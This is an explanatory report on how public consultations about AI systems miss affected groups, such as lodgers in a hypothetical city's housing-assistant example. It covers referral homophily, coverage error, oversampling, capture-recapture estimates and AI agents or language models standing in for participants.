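A panel can reserve a place for a lodger, but the city still has to find a lodger to fill it. G never appears in the referral chains because nobody recommends G, and organisers can miss people for several other reasons. The next table groups the people missed by where selection fails, with invented examples from the city.

| Whom the organisers miss | Example in the city | Where selection fails |
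|---|---|---|
| Isolates | Lodger who works nights and knows no other renters | Nobody can refer them |
| Groups with no link to a seed | Foreign students who rent from one landlord and know only each other | No chain of referrals leads into the group |
| People whom others know but don't think to name | Lodger whose host thinks of them as a friend who helps with the rent | The question does not bring them to mind |
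| People who avoid being named | Undocumented worker who rents a bed for cash | Friends withhold the name, or the person refuses to take part |
| People cut off by language or lack of internet | Tenant who cannot read the city's online form | They cannot use the invitation |
| People who do not know the system affects them | Tenant whose landlord used the assistant to write an eviction letter | They see no reason to respond |

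One person can belong in several rows. The night worker may also avoid officials and have no idea that the housing assistant exists.

### Cases from AI projects

Isolates are the hardest to document. A project that recruits through contacts has no record of people who have no contacts, so its organisers need another source, such as a census, to find out whom they missed. The researchers in rural Uganda had such a source, and up to 27% of the men may have been outside the main network. The developer of a general chatbot has no list of everyone its answers affect, so it is hard to say how many isolates AI consultations miss.

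*Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) provides a clearer example of a group without a link to any seed. It considers how to involve queer people in collecting speech data, and one option is to recruit through Queer in AI, a community of queer AI researchers. Most of its members come from richer countries and speak English, so the paper warns that recruiting there could favour people with historical privilege. Queer people elsewhere may know each other well and still have no contact with anyone in Queer in AI. This is a warning about a recruitment plan, though, rather than a measurement of whom it missed.

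The young unmarried men in Uganda were well known to their neighbours but went unnamed because the neighbours did not think of them as heads of household. Some AI projects have deliberately left out people in a similar position. Kim and colleagues cite a tool for healthcare workers whose developers did not recruit patients, partly because patients were harder to engage and had a less direct relationship to the system. That relationship is less direct only in that patients do not operate the tool, and they may have more at stake in its mistakes than the staff do.

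The usual terms for stakeholders may encourage practitioners to leave people out. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes a common distinction between primary stakeholders, whom a firm affects directly, and secondary stakeholders, whose relationship with the firm is less clear. It also notes that in participatory design, practitioners are expected to identify "key" stakeholders and prioritize their concerns. A practitioner who asks colleagues to name key stakeholders will probably hear about few secondary ones.

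Referral can help organisers reach people who avoid officials, but friends can protect someone by not referring them. In the Kampala survey of men who have sex with men, recruitment slowed sharply after police made arrests. The evidence from AI projects is thinner. One researcher told Kim and colleagues that community groups that refuse to take part may distrust researchers and their institutions. This was the researcher's interpretation, and Kim and colleagues did not interview the groups.

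Language and internet access cause more visible gaps. OpenAI's worldwide survey required participants to read English. A project on machine translation for African languages with little digital text did much better on language. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), community members helped create new datasets and benchmarks. The project recruited online, which helped it reach speakers who lived far apart, but speakers without an internet connection would have had difficulty joining. *The urban right to AI* also points out that many participatory projects depend on funding for translation, training and continuing payment.

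*Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) reports that the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends particular attention to people with limited internet access, older people, people with disabilities and historically excluded populations. Partnership on AI's *Stakeholder Engagement for Responsible AI* warns that the people whom AI affects most are often left out, and that the gap in access to digital tools is widening. Neither estimates how many people consultations miss for this reason.

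People who know about AI may not know that a particular system affects them. Collective Constitutional AI screened out people who had paid little attention to generative AI, but even someone who uses a chatbot every day may not know that one wrote their landlord's letter. That person would not volunteer for a consultation about the housing assistant, and their friends would not think to recommend them. If a survey asked whether the assistant affected them, they would answer incorrectly.

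### How homophily delays or blocks referrals

Homophily, the tendency of people to know others like themselves, can cause referrals to miss a group even when none of its members is isolated. Suppose lodgers make up 10% of the city's renters, and the officials start a referral chain with one union tenant. If each person names two new people, four waves produce 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 names.

If tenants named other renters without regard to how they rent, each name would have a 10% chance of belonging to a lodger, and the chance of finding no lodger among 30 names would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If tenants instead mostly know other tenants and name a lodger only 1% of the time, that chance rises to 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. After six waves and 126 names, it is still 28%. If no tenant knows a lodger, it stays at 100% however long the officials continue.

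The officials also miss lodgers if they first meet one in the final wave, because they never ask that person for the names of others. If they had met that lodger in the first wave, homophily would have helped them, because lodgers would mostly have named other lodgers.

*Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes* (Wagner, Singer and colleagues, 2017) studied these effects on simulated networks of 10,000 people, usually with a 20% minority group. Each new person formed links with ten others, preferring popular people and, to a degree the researchers varied, people from their own group or from the other one. The researchers then drew samples by several methods, including snowball sampling that started from a randomly chosen person.

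With complete homophily, people know only members of their own group, so a snowball sample that starts with one person can't reach the other group, even if the groups are the same size. Errors in snowball samples grew as group membership had more influence on who knew whom, and they grew most when the groups were also unequal in size.

Wagner and colleagues measured these errors by checking whether the minority was as prominent among the people with the most links in each sample as it was in the whole network. These are not the errors that matter most in a consultation, because a group could be missing from the top of a ranking by links and still have its fair share of places in the sample. By this measure, moderate homophily made the minority look more prominent than it was, and the errors were larger in networks where people preferred the other group.

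They also found little distortion in a real network with a good deal of homophily, the Slovak social network Pokec. About 1.1 million Pokec users gave their age, and 92% of the links between them joined people in the same age group (31 and under, or over 31). The samples still preserved the prominence of the older minority very well. A sample can therefore be useful despite some homophily, at least when researchers can start from any user at random.

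The city's officials don't have that option, which also limits what they can learn from the method that did best in the simulations, a random walk through the network. At each step, the walker had a 15% chance of jumping to a random person anywhere in the network, which could take it out of a closed group. Making such jumps requires a list of the population.

Homophily can also affect who becomes well known. *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017) found that a group's visibility depends on how people choose their contacts as well as on the group's size. *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022), a review, explains that homophily can put a minority at a disadvantage by limiting its links to the larger group. If lodgers know only other lodgers, even the most popular lodger cannot have more contacts than there are lodgers in the city.

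Having fewer links can also delay an invitation. *The Homophily Principle in Social Network Analysis* (2020) reports that minority groups on social media receive information more slowly than the majority. A lodger might hear about an online consultation only after it has closed. The review also notes that remote and hard-to-reach minorities are often missing from the network data researchers use to check their models, so tests on real networks may understate how many people referrals miss.

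### How large the error can be

Suppose organisers cannot reach 15% of a population, and 80% of those people support a rule. Among the other 85%, support is 48%. True support is

0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 48% = 12% + 40.8% = 52.8%.

A perfect sample of the people whom the organisers can reach gives 48%, so a rule with majority support appears to lack it. The coverage error is

share missed × (support among those reached − support among those missed),

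or 0.15 × (48 − 80) = −4.8 percentage points. The number of participants does not appear in the formula, so recruiting more people from the same 85% cannot reduce the error.

A larger sample can even make the result more misleading. The next table assumes that the organisers draw a simple random sample of the people they can reach and that exactly 48% of the sample supports the rule.

| Participants | 95% confidence interval | Contains the true 52.8%? |
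|---|---|---|
| 400 | 43.1% to 52.9% | Just |
| 1,000 | 44.9% to 51.1% | No |
| 10,000 | 47.0% to 49.0% | No |

A confidence interval accounts for chance in sampling the people the organisers can reach, but not for the absence of those they can't. Even with 10,000 participants, the organisers could be wrongly confident that most people oppose a rule or have no opinion on it.

The error depends on how much the missing people's views differ from the others'. If 48% of the missing people also supported the rule, there would be no error. If more than about 61% of them supported it, the true majority would be in favour. If the organisers know nothing about the missing people's views, they can say only that true support lies between 40.8%, if none of the missing people support the rule, and 55.8%, if all of them do. To calculate even this range, they need to know that 15% are missing, which they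 may have to estimate.

If the missing people were 2% of the population instead of 15%, the error in the total would be only about 0.6 points. But the organisers would still know nothing about that group's reasons, which may be the ones they most need to hear in a consultation on evictions. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that exclusion does particular damage in unusual cases, where the right answer may depend on legitimate disagreement as well as technical accuracy. It warns that AI systems can end up with the values of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, or of people with institutional power, and apply them to everyone else.

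The error grows if the missing people also have more at stake. Suppose the organisers follow the proportional principle and decide that each person in the missing 15% should have three times the weight of each reachable person. Support for the rule would then be (0.45 × 80% + 0.85 × 48%) / 1.30, or about 59%. A perfect sample of reachable people still gives 48%, so the error rises from 4.8 points to about 11.

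### People whom developers know about but do not involve

Organisers also leave out people they know about. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Most of their questions were about one system each person had worked on, so that people would describe what they had done rather than what they thought was best.

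The next table compares the groups that respondents said their system affected with the groups they had involved.

| Group | Said the system affected them | Involved them |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| General public | 28% | 4% |

Even if every respondent who involved affected non-users or the general public was among the 32%, about two-thirds of that 32% did not involve affected non-users, and about six in seven did not involve the general public. These practitioners already knew, without a better search, that their system affected other people. By contrast, 58% of all respondents had involved typical users, and 23% had involved outside subject experts.

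Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. They found no significant difference for users, affected non-users or the public. This is weak evidence that expected impact makes no difference, since only about five of the 130 respondents had involved the public. But it does suggest that practitioners don't routinely involve people just because they expect the system to affect them.

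Respondents gave mostly commercial reasons. The most common were understanding stakeholders' needs (58%) and concerns (52%), making the system easier to use (48%) and meeting customers' expectations (41%). Only 11% wanted to give the people affected by the system a say. By contrast, when Kallina and colleagues reviewed guidance on responsible AI from 29 organisations outside the private sector, they found that 26 recommended involving stakeholders as a way to share power over decisions.

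The survey answers alone leave some doubt about the motive, because needs and concerns are not commercial in themselves. The interviews give more direct evidence of a commercial motive. Several interviewees said the underlying aim was a system that would sell, and eight of the ten saw possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what stakeholders might tell them. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared mainly about bad publicity.

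A company's contacts probably strengthen these motives. It can easily reach its customers, its users and its own lawyers, but it may have no way to contact a lodger whose landlord uses its product. Finding that lodger would cost money, and the lodger might raise an objection the company does not want to hear.

Involving someone does not always give them much influence either. Respondents most often asked outsiders to test prototypes (42%) or usability (41%), and eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement came late in development. By then, a lodger might persuade the developers to reword the assistant's eviction advice but not to reconsider whether it should give any. *The urban right to AI* makes a similar point about organisations that adopt the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda.

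The survey itself relied on people who were easy to reach. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 respondents through Prolific and the rest through their own online networks, and the sample was mostly male and based in the UK. The invitations mentioned stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people who favour it. Kallina and colleagues expect that less interested practitioners would involve even fewer groups, which is plausible but can't be tested with the survey data.

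Practitioners often know that their samples are narrow. In a 2024 study by Kallina and Singh, cited by Kim and colleagues, 70% of the AI practitioners interviewed said their samples were not inclusive enough. They found some groups hard to identify and contact, and thought those groups had little incentive to take part. The figure is based on practitioners' opinions of their own samples, so it does not measure how many people they missed. Practitioners would not notice the absence of a group they had never thought about, such as lodgers.

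### When a group's best-placed members speak for it

Suppose the officials eventually find someone to speak for lodgers. She rented a room without a contract ten years ago and now runs a housing charity. She understands evictions and is used to meetings. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), Táíwò explains why her getting into the meeting is a reason for caution.

Táíwò, a philosopher, accepts the basic claims of standpoint epistemology, which are that what people know depends partly on their position in society, that marginalised people are better placed to learn some things, and that research should take account of this. He objects to a common way of applying them, which is to defer to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present.

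Táíwò argues that being in the rooms where decisions are made is an advantage, and that people often gain it through earlier advantages. Education, immigration law and prison all filter people out along the way, so those who get through are likely to differ systematically from the people they are then expected to represent. If everyone else defers to them, the group's most advantaged members gain control over its political agenda and resources, which he calls elite capture.

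Táíwò uses himself as an example. A journalist offered to hand a story over to him because she did not know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor community she had in mind. US immigration law had favoured skilled workers such as his parents, whose resources helped him get into advanced classes and then university. These advantages separated him from the people in the story and also made it likely that someone would ask him to speak for them. He contrasts people like himself with those most affected by injustice, who are more likely to be in prison, short of work or among the 44% of the world's population who, by his figure, had no internet access.

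The argument applies closely to referral. The charity director is easier to find than G because she has contacts, speaks confidently and has time to attend. These advantages may also give her different priorities from G's. She might want the assistant to tell lodgers about their legal rights, while G might be more afraid that the landlord will find out who asked.

Táíwò also doubts that people reliably learn from suffering, which can give someone insight but can also do lasting damage. This counts more against treating G as an expert on housing than against asking what G wants. G needs no special wisdom to describe G's own fears, but would need to know other lodgers to describe theirs.

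One reply is that an imperfect spokesperson is better than none. An interviewee in the study by Kim and colleagues took this view of a stakeholder group they had left out, and the introduction to Jacobin's interview *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) notes that including people from long-excluded groups brings in perspectives that others may lack. Táíwò largely concedes the point. He says that such a person may well know more than anyone else present, and that deferring to them is often an improvement on what came before and may be the best option if nothing about the room can change.

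But he thinks people should try to change who gets into the room. His example is Flint, Michigan, where the tap water became contaminated with lead after officials switched its source in 2014. The emergency manager in charge during the switch was Black, like many residents, but that did not protect them. Residents collected water samples from their neighbours and worked with scientists who had laboratories to show that the state's reassuring report was wrong. Their evidence came from many households, so they did not have to rely on one person to speak for everyone.

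Whether an imperfect spokesperson is better than none also depends on how the organisers use the answers. The case for including one is convincing when they are collecting objections, because the charity director may raise a problem that nobody else in the room has thought of, and the officials can check it whether or not she is typical.

The reply can fail when the goal is to estimate support. In the earlier example, the organisers missed 15% of the population, and 80% of those people supported the rule. Suppose the organisers now reach only the best-placed members of that group, find that 55% of them support the rule, and use this figure for the whole 15%. Their estimate rises from 48% to about 49%, slightly closer to the true 52.8%. If only 30% of them support the rule, the estimate falls to 45.3%, which is worse than leaving the group out. Using the best-placed members' answers improves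 the estimate only if their level of support is closer to the whole group's than the rest of the population's is.

The officials cannot check this without hearing from other lodgers. Until they do, they can record the director's objections under her own name, but they should not report that lodgers support the rule just because she does.

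## Reaching missed groups and checking coverage

The charity director can't tell the officials what other lodgers think, but she may be able to introduce them to some. An introduction costs very little, so it makes sense to try that first, then hire interviewers or translators if lodgers are still missing from the consultation.

### Starting the search in more places

The remedy that takes the least work is to choose at least one seed from every role on the stakeholder list, including roles with no one named yet. In the earlier example, a referral chain that began with a union tenant had a 74% chance of producing 30 names without any lodgers. A chain that begins with a lodger is much less likely to miss other lodgers. The main requirement is staff time to find that first person.

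This remedy fails if the seeds have different jobs but all belong to the same circle. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied how people who use AI as a research assistant would like to correct it. They recruited 12 participants from several disciplines through personal academic networks, which was a reasonable way to reach researchers. If the city's officials also relied on their own contacts, they could easily find a lawyer, a landlord and a housing officer but nobody who rents a room informally.

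A seed may also have nobody to refer. G has no recorded recommendations, so a chain that started with G would end there.

To reach isolated people, the officials can go to places where lodgers are likely to be, such as laundrettes, food banks and the bus stops that night workers use at dawn. In a systematic version of this, which public health researchers call time-location sampling, the officials would list places and times, draw some at random, and send interviewers to ask people there whether they pay to live in someone else's home.

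Frequent visitors to these places are more likely to be included. A lodger who uses a laundrette four times a week is four times as likely to be there at a randomly chosen time as one who goes once a week. The interviewers should ask how often people come, and the analyst should give the frequent visitor's answers a quarter of the weight of the weekly visitor's.

Interviewers would have to work at unsociable hours and speak to many people who are not lodgers. If 1 in 20 people at the laundrette is a lodger, they would need about 200 conversations to find ten. They would also miss anyone who never goes to the chosen places, and some lodgers would not admit their living arrangements to a stranger from the city.

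### Working through partner organisations

A lodger who avoids city staff may trust a food bank or a place of worship. The officials can ask these organisations to pass on invitations or to help decide whom to invite. They should ask several, since each will mostly know its own members or visitors.

Few AI projects have let community groups help choose participants. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 papers about AI projects that used participatory methods. In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose the participants. Only six built relationships with community groups that helped select participants, and only three involved community members throughout the project. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 asked only once.

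These figures could be consistent with the finding by Kim and colleagues that 22 of 37 projects had recruited through organisations, because a charity can forward an invitation without having any say in who takes part. The two reviews also selected their papers differently. Delgado and colleagues searched mainly computing conferences, so they may have missed projects that community groups ran without publishing an academic paper.

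They also interviewed 12 researchers who had written the papers. One said the team had started with people it could easily contact and had left out the groups it most wanted to benefit. Another had begun a project lasting several years in the hope of finding outside funding later. If the money runs out, the researchers may have to leave early, which would give the community good reason to distrust the next invitation.

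*The urban right to AI* illustrates how much work a lasting partnership takes. Over two years, a project in Montréal worked with 30 community organisations to train an image generator to produce more inclusive designs for public spaces. The communities contributed 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria, and the resulting dataset contains 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. In a later workshop, residents preferred the newly trained model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, so the training had moved the images towards what they wanted. They had no preference in the other 1,100, just over half of the total. The project could still have missed people outside the 30 organisations.

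### Paying people and translating the questions

Some people hear about a consultation but cannot afford to miss a shift, have nobody to look after their children, or do not speak the language well enough. The officials can pay participants, provide childcare and hold interviews in several languages.

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) combined payment with targeted recruitment. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, wanted to know what rules people from historically marginalised groups in the United States would choose for a chatbot. An outside company recruited 44 people for four groups: women (12), Latino participants (9), African Americans (11) and Southeast Asians (12). Each group held two video discussions, with different people in each. Participants received $150 each for about two hours, which came to $6,600 in total. The project also needed a professional moderator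 and outside experts.

Participants discussed example conversations with a chatbot. Experts on online abuse had suggested the themes, but in each group's first session the moderator asked what was missing, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second session. They then turned the participants' comments into 38 rules and compared them with rules that developers had written for the models Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2.

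The next table covers four of the researchers' ten categories and gives the share of each set of rules that fell into each one. If a rule belonged to more than one category, the researchers counted it once in each.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
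| Humility, such as not making assumptions about the user | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |

Participants in the discussions also gave reasons that would be useful to a city planning a housing assistant. In one example, a chatbot told someone from rural Southeast Asia that they no longer qualified for a scholarship because they had worked for five years. A participant thought the chatbot should have said it could not tell whether they qualified, and directed them somewhere that could better assess their situation. A housing assistant could make the same mistake if it judged a lodger's rights from a few typed sentences.

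The choice of participants may not have caused the differences in the rules. Participants were responding to conversations about offensive or biased speech, while developers drew on other sources, including human rights documents. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to hold the same discussions with a general sample of Americans. The developers' rules also covered subjects the participants did not raise, such as long-term risks in Claude's case. Targeted recruitment is therefore better for finding gaps in existing rules than for replacing them.

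Even with payment, participants had to speak fluent English and appear on video, although they did not give their names to the moderator or the researchers. A lodger who spoke little English could not have joined, and an undocumented one might have refused to appear on camera whatever the payment. To include both, the city will need interviewers who speak their languages and a way for people to take part off camera. It should also check whether the payment would reduce a participant's housing benefit.

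### Reserving places on a panel

If the officials want a small panel to discuss the rules, chance alone can leave a group out. Even when everyone can be selected and agrees to serve, a random panel of 15 has a 46% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Reserving a place for that group removes the risk, if the officials can find someone to fill it.

*The urban right to AI* proposes standing panels of 12 to 18 people to oversee a city's AI systems. Organisers would choose most members by stratified sampling, dividing the population into groups and selecting people from each. A limited number of seats would go to stakeholders under published criteria. City staff would advise the panel but not vote. The panel would meet every three months and could recommend that the city pause, revise or withdraw a system.

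For the housing assistant, the city might fill 13 places by stratified sampling and reserve two more, one for a lodger and one for a small landlord. Sampling most of the members limits the influence of organised groups, and the reserved places include people whom such a small sample would probably miss.

The city would have to keep paying for members' time, childcare and translation as long as the panel existed. Even then, the lodger would have only one vote in 15 on evictions. Someone who serves for years may also grow tired, or come to think more like an official than a lodger. The proposal includes term limits, rotation, rules on conflicts of interest, and a warning against treating any member as a representative of a whole group. No one has yet tested it over the full period in which a city buys, uses and retires an AI system.

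### Oversampling a small group

Reserved places suit a panel that will discuss the rules. If the officials want to estimate what share of a small group supports a rule, they can oversample the group, which means interviewing more of its members than a proportional sample would include.

Suppose lodgers make up 5% of the population and the city can afford 200 interviews. A proportional sample would include ten lodgers. The usual margin of error at the 95% level, for a simple random sample of n people who are evenly divided on a question, is

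1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

For ten lodgers, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points, so an even split among them would be compatible with true support anywhere from 19% to 81%. For 50 lodgers, it is about 14 points.

Lodgers would then make up 25% of the sample but only 5% of the population. To correct the overall result, the analyst weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each lodger gets a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, and everyone else gets 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27.

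Unequal weights make the overall estimate less precise. The effective sample size is the number of people in an equally weighted random sample that would give the same precision:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 200² / (50 × 0.2² + 150 × 1.27²) ≈ 165.

| | Proportional sample | With oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lodgers interviewed | 10 | 50 |
| Other people interviewed | 190 | 150 |
| Margin of error for lodgers | 31 points | 14 points |
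| Effective total sample | 200 | about 165 |
| Margin of error for everyone | 6.9 points | 7.6 points |

This is usually a good trade. The officials learn much more about lodgers and lose less than one point of precision on the overall result.

They must use the weights, though. If 80% of lodgers and 40% of other people support a rule, true support is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 40% = 42%. Without weights, the sample would give 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. If the officials think lodgers deserve more influence because they have more at stake, they should openly choose a larger weight and explain it. Leaving out the correction would give lodgers extra influence that depends only on how many of them the city happened to interview.

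The main difficulty is finding 50 lodgers. If the officials approached people at random, they would have to screen about 1,000 to find 50 members of a 5% group, or 5,000 for a 1% group, even if everyone answered. Asking the housing charity for 50 names would be much easier, but those lodgers would not be a random sample, so the margin of 14 points would no longer describe the uncertainty. Oversampling also cannot reach people who have no chance of being selected.

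### Estimating how many people are still missing

If the officials search for lodgers in two different ways, they can use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many they missed. Ecologists count animals the same way, by marking those they catch and checking how many marked animals appear in a later catch.

Suppose referral finds 60 lodgers and street outreach finds 40, with 12 people on both lists. Outreach found 40 lodgers, and 12 of those, or 30%, were already on the referral list. If this is typical of all lodgers, the 60 people found by referral are 30% of the total. The estimated total is therefore

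60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

The officials have seen 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different people, which leaves an estimated 112 unseen.

The estimate is rough because it depends on the small number of people on both lists. If 9 people had been on both, the estimate would have been about 267, and if 15 had been, it would have been 160. The officials also have to recognise when the same person is on both lists, which is difficult when lodgers don't want to give their names. If they miss some matches, the overlap will look too small and the estimate will be too high. Lodgers who move in or out of the city between the two searches can also distort the estimate.

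A more serious problem is dependence between the lists. The method assumes that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other, but a sociable lodger is probably easier to find both by referral and on the street. In the next example, the true number of lodgers is 280, and 120 of them are well connected.

| | Well-connected lodgers | Other lodgers | All lodgers |
|---|---|---|---|
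| True number | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| On the referral list | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| On the outreach list | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| On both lists | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Estimated number | 120 | 160 | 200 |

Within each group, the two lists are independent and the estimate is correct. When the officials combine the groups, they get the same 60, 40 and 12 as before and underestimate the total by 80. The well-connected lodgers are more likely to be on each list, so the overlap is larger than it would be if everyone were equally easy to find.

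The officials could reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each group, but they would need to know which lodgers were well connected. The estimate for the other lodgers would also depend on the one person among them who appeared on both lists. If that person had been missing from either list, the officials could not have made an estimate for that group.

Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If outreach workers skip anyone who says they have already taken part, fewer people will appear on both lists. An overlap of 6 instead of 12 would double the estimate to 400.

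Some people may have no chance of being on either list. Suppose the city has another 100 lodgers who know nobody and never visit the places where outreach workers go. They wouldn't change the counts on either list, so the estimate would stay the same. The officials should choose two methods that miss people for different reasons, such as referral and interviews at a food bank. A third list would help them check whether the first two depend on each other, though it could miss the same isolated people.

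Even a good estimate of how many people are missing doesn't show what they think, but it can help the officials decide whether to keep searching. If 112 of 200 lodgers have not been found, the officials have little reason to assume that the 88 they found are typical.

### People who speak for others

If the officials run out of time or money before they find enough lodgers, they could ask someone else to speak for the rest, as AI projects often do. Delgado and colleagues describe projects in which teachers played the part of children, actors played patients, and policy-makers summarised what affected people wanted. One interviewee had asked the company's own employees to represent groups with similar backgrounds, but acknowledged that people who work at a technology company may not be typical of those groups.

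People close to a group may not share its priorities. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives the example of autistic people. Their carers and relatives may campaign for medical treatment, and as a result autistic people's own preference for less stigma and for changes that would include them has received less attention.

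The charity director can tell the officials which legal problems lodgers bring to her, and they can check her account against her case records. She has less authority to say whether lodgers would accept a higher risk of eviction in return for more privacy.

### AI agents that speak for people

Some lodgers may have time for one interview but not for several evening meetings. An AI agent could interview them and then take part in discussions on their behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 746 people recruited through Prolific, using quotas based on the US population.

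Each participant tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy by itself. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single model. Participants rated the first two about equally fair.

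These results suggest that an agent is a reasonable second choice for someone who would otherwise miss the discussion. They do not show how it compares with an ordinary meeting, because nobody in the study held a discussion with other people. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare the agents with such a discussion. A person who is absent has less opportunity to hear an argument and reconsider, and participants changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part themselves (by an average of 15.4 percentage points) than when an agent took part for them (13.9).

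An agent's influence also depended on its instructions. Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 discussions in which AI models played both the people and their agents. The final budget was closer to a simulated person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative or stated its preferences in numbers. Speaking later also helped, and the choice of model made a difference. Two lodgers with the same opinion could therefore differ in influence because one was better at instructing an agent. The city could reduce this risk by giving every agent the same model, instructions and word limit, and by varying the speaking order.

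Agents can also agree too easily. When the researchers had them write policies in ordinary language, every discussion ended in agreement at the earliest possible round. The researchers then had the agents divide a budget instead, because more money for one priority meant less for another. If agents for landlords and lodgers agreed on an eviction rule that quickly, the officials should suspect that the agents had not properly represented the two groups' disagreement.

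Most importantly, this kind of agent needs a person to interview. If the city has already found a lodger, the agent could help that person take part in more discussions, but it would not find anyone else. The study's participants all came from an online panel.

Asking a language model to answer as a typical lodger would be cheaper than the interview. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of imitation with 3,200 human participants, 16 demographic identities and four models. They asked people about their own group's experience and opinions, and asked outsiders to answer as if they belonged to the group. They then checked which answers the models' imitations resembled more.

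When asked what life was like for a member of the group, the models often sounded more like outsiders than like members. The researchers compared answers from each of the four models using six measures of similarity, making 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of the comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary people. One model, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, dwelt on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

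The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members on nearly every measure, which made the groups look more uniform than they were. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, did not solve the problem. GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

Wang and colleagues trace both problems to how the models are trained. Online text rarely records its author's identity, and outsiders may have written much of the text that mentions a group. Training also rewards a model for producing likely answers, which leaves out unusual ones. They ran the models in mid-2023, so their figures may not apply to current models. They expect the problems to continue as long as developers train models in the same way, but this would have to be tested on newer models.

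The results were better for some other tasks. When the models judged whether a message was offensive, their answers were not noticeably more like those of outsiders, partly because the answers varied little from one identity to another. For brainstorming, giving the models random personal details, such as a pet or a favourite meal, produced at least as wide a range of ideas as giving them a race or gender. The officials could therefore use a model to suggest problems a lodger might face and then ask real lodgers which ones matter, but they should not count the model's answers as lodgers' votes.

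### What to publish about selection

Partnership on AI's draft guidance recommends specifying the stakeholder groups and keeping strong documentation. *The urban right to AI* adds that a city should record whose experience is still absent. The officials need to do this without exposing anyone. If only one lodger took part, publishing that person's neighbourhood and job could be enough for a landlord to recognise them. With that limit, the city should publish:

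- the target population, who defined it, and the reasons for excluding anyone;
- how the organisers searched, including the seeds' roles, the referral question, the places they visited and the partner organisations;
- how many people they approached through each channel, and how many took part, refused or did not reply;
- the payment, languages and other support they offered;
- the number of participants in each role, with both weighted and unweighted results;
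- who spoke on behalf of others, on what authority, and the model and instructions behind any AI agent;
- the groups still missing, any estimate of their size and the assumptions behind it, and the rules that their absence could affect most.
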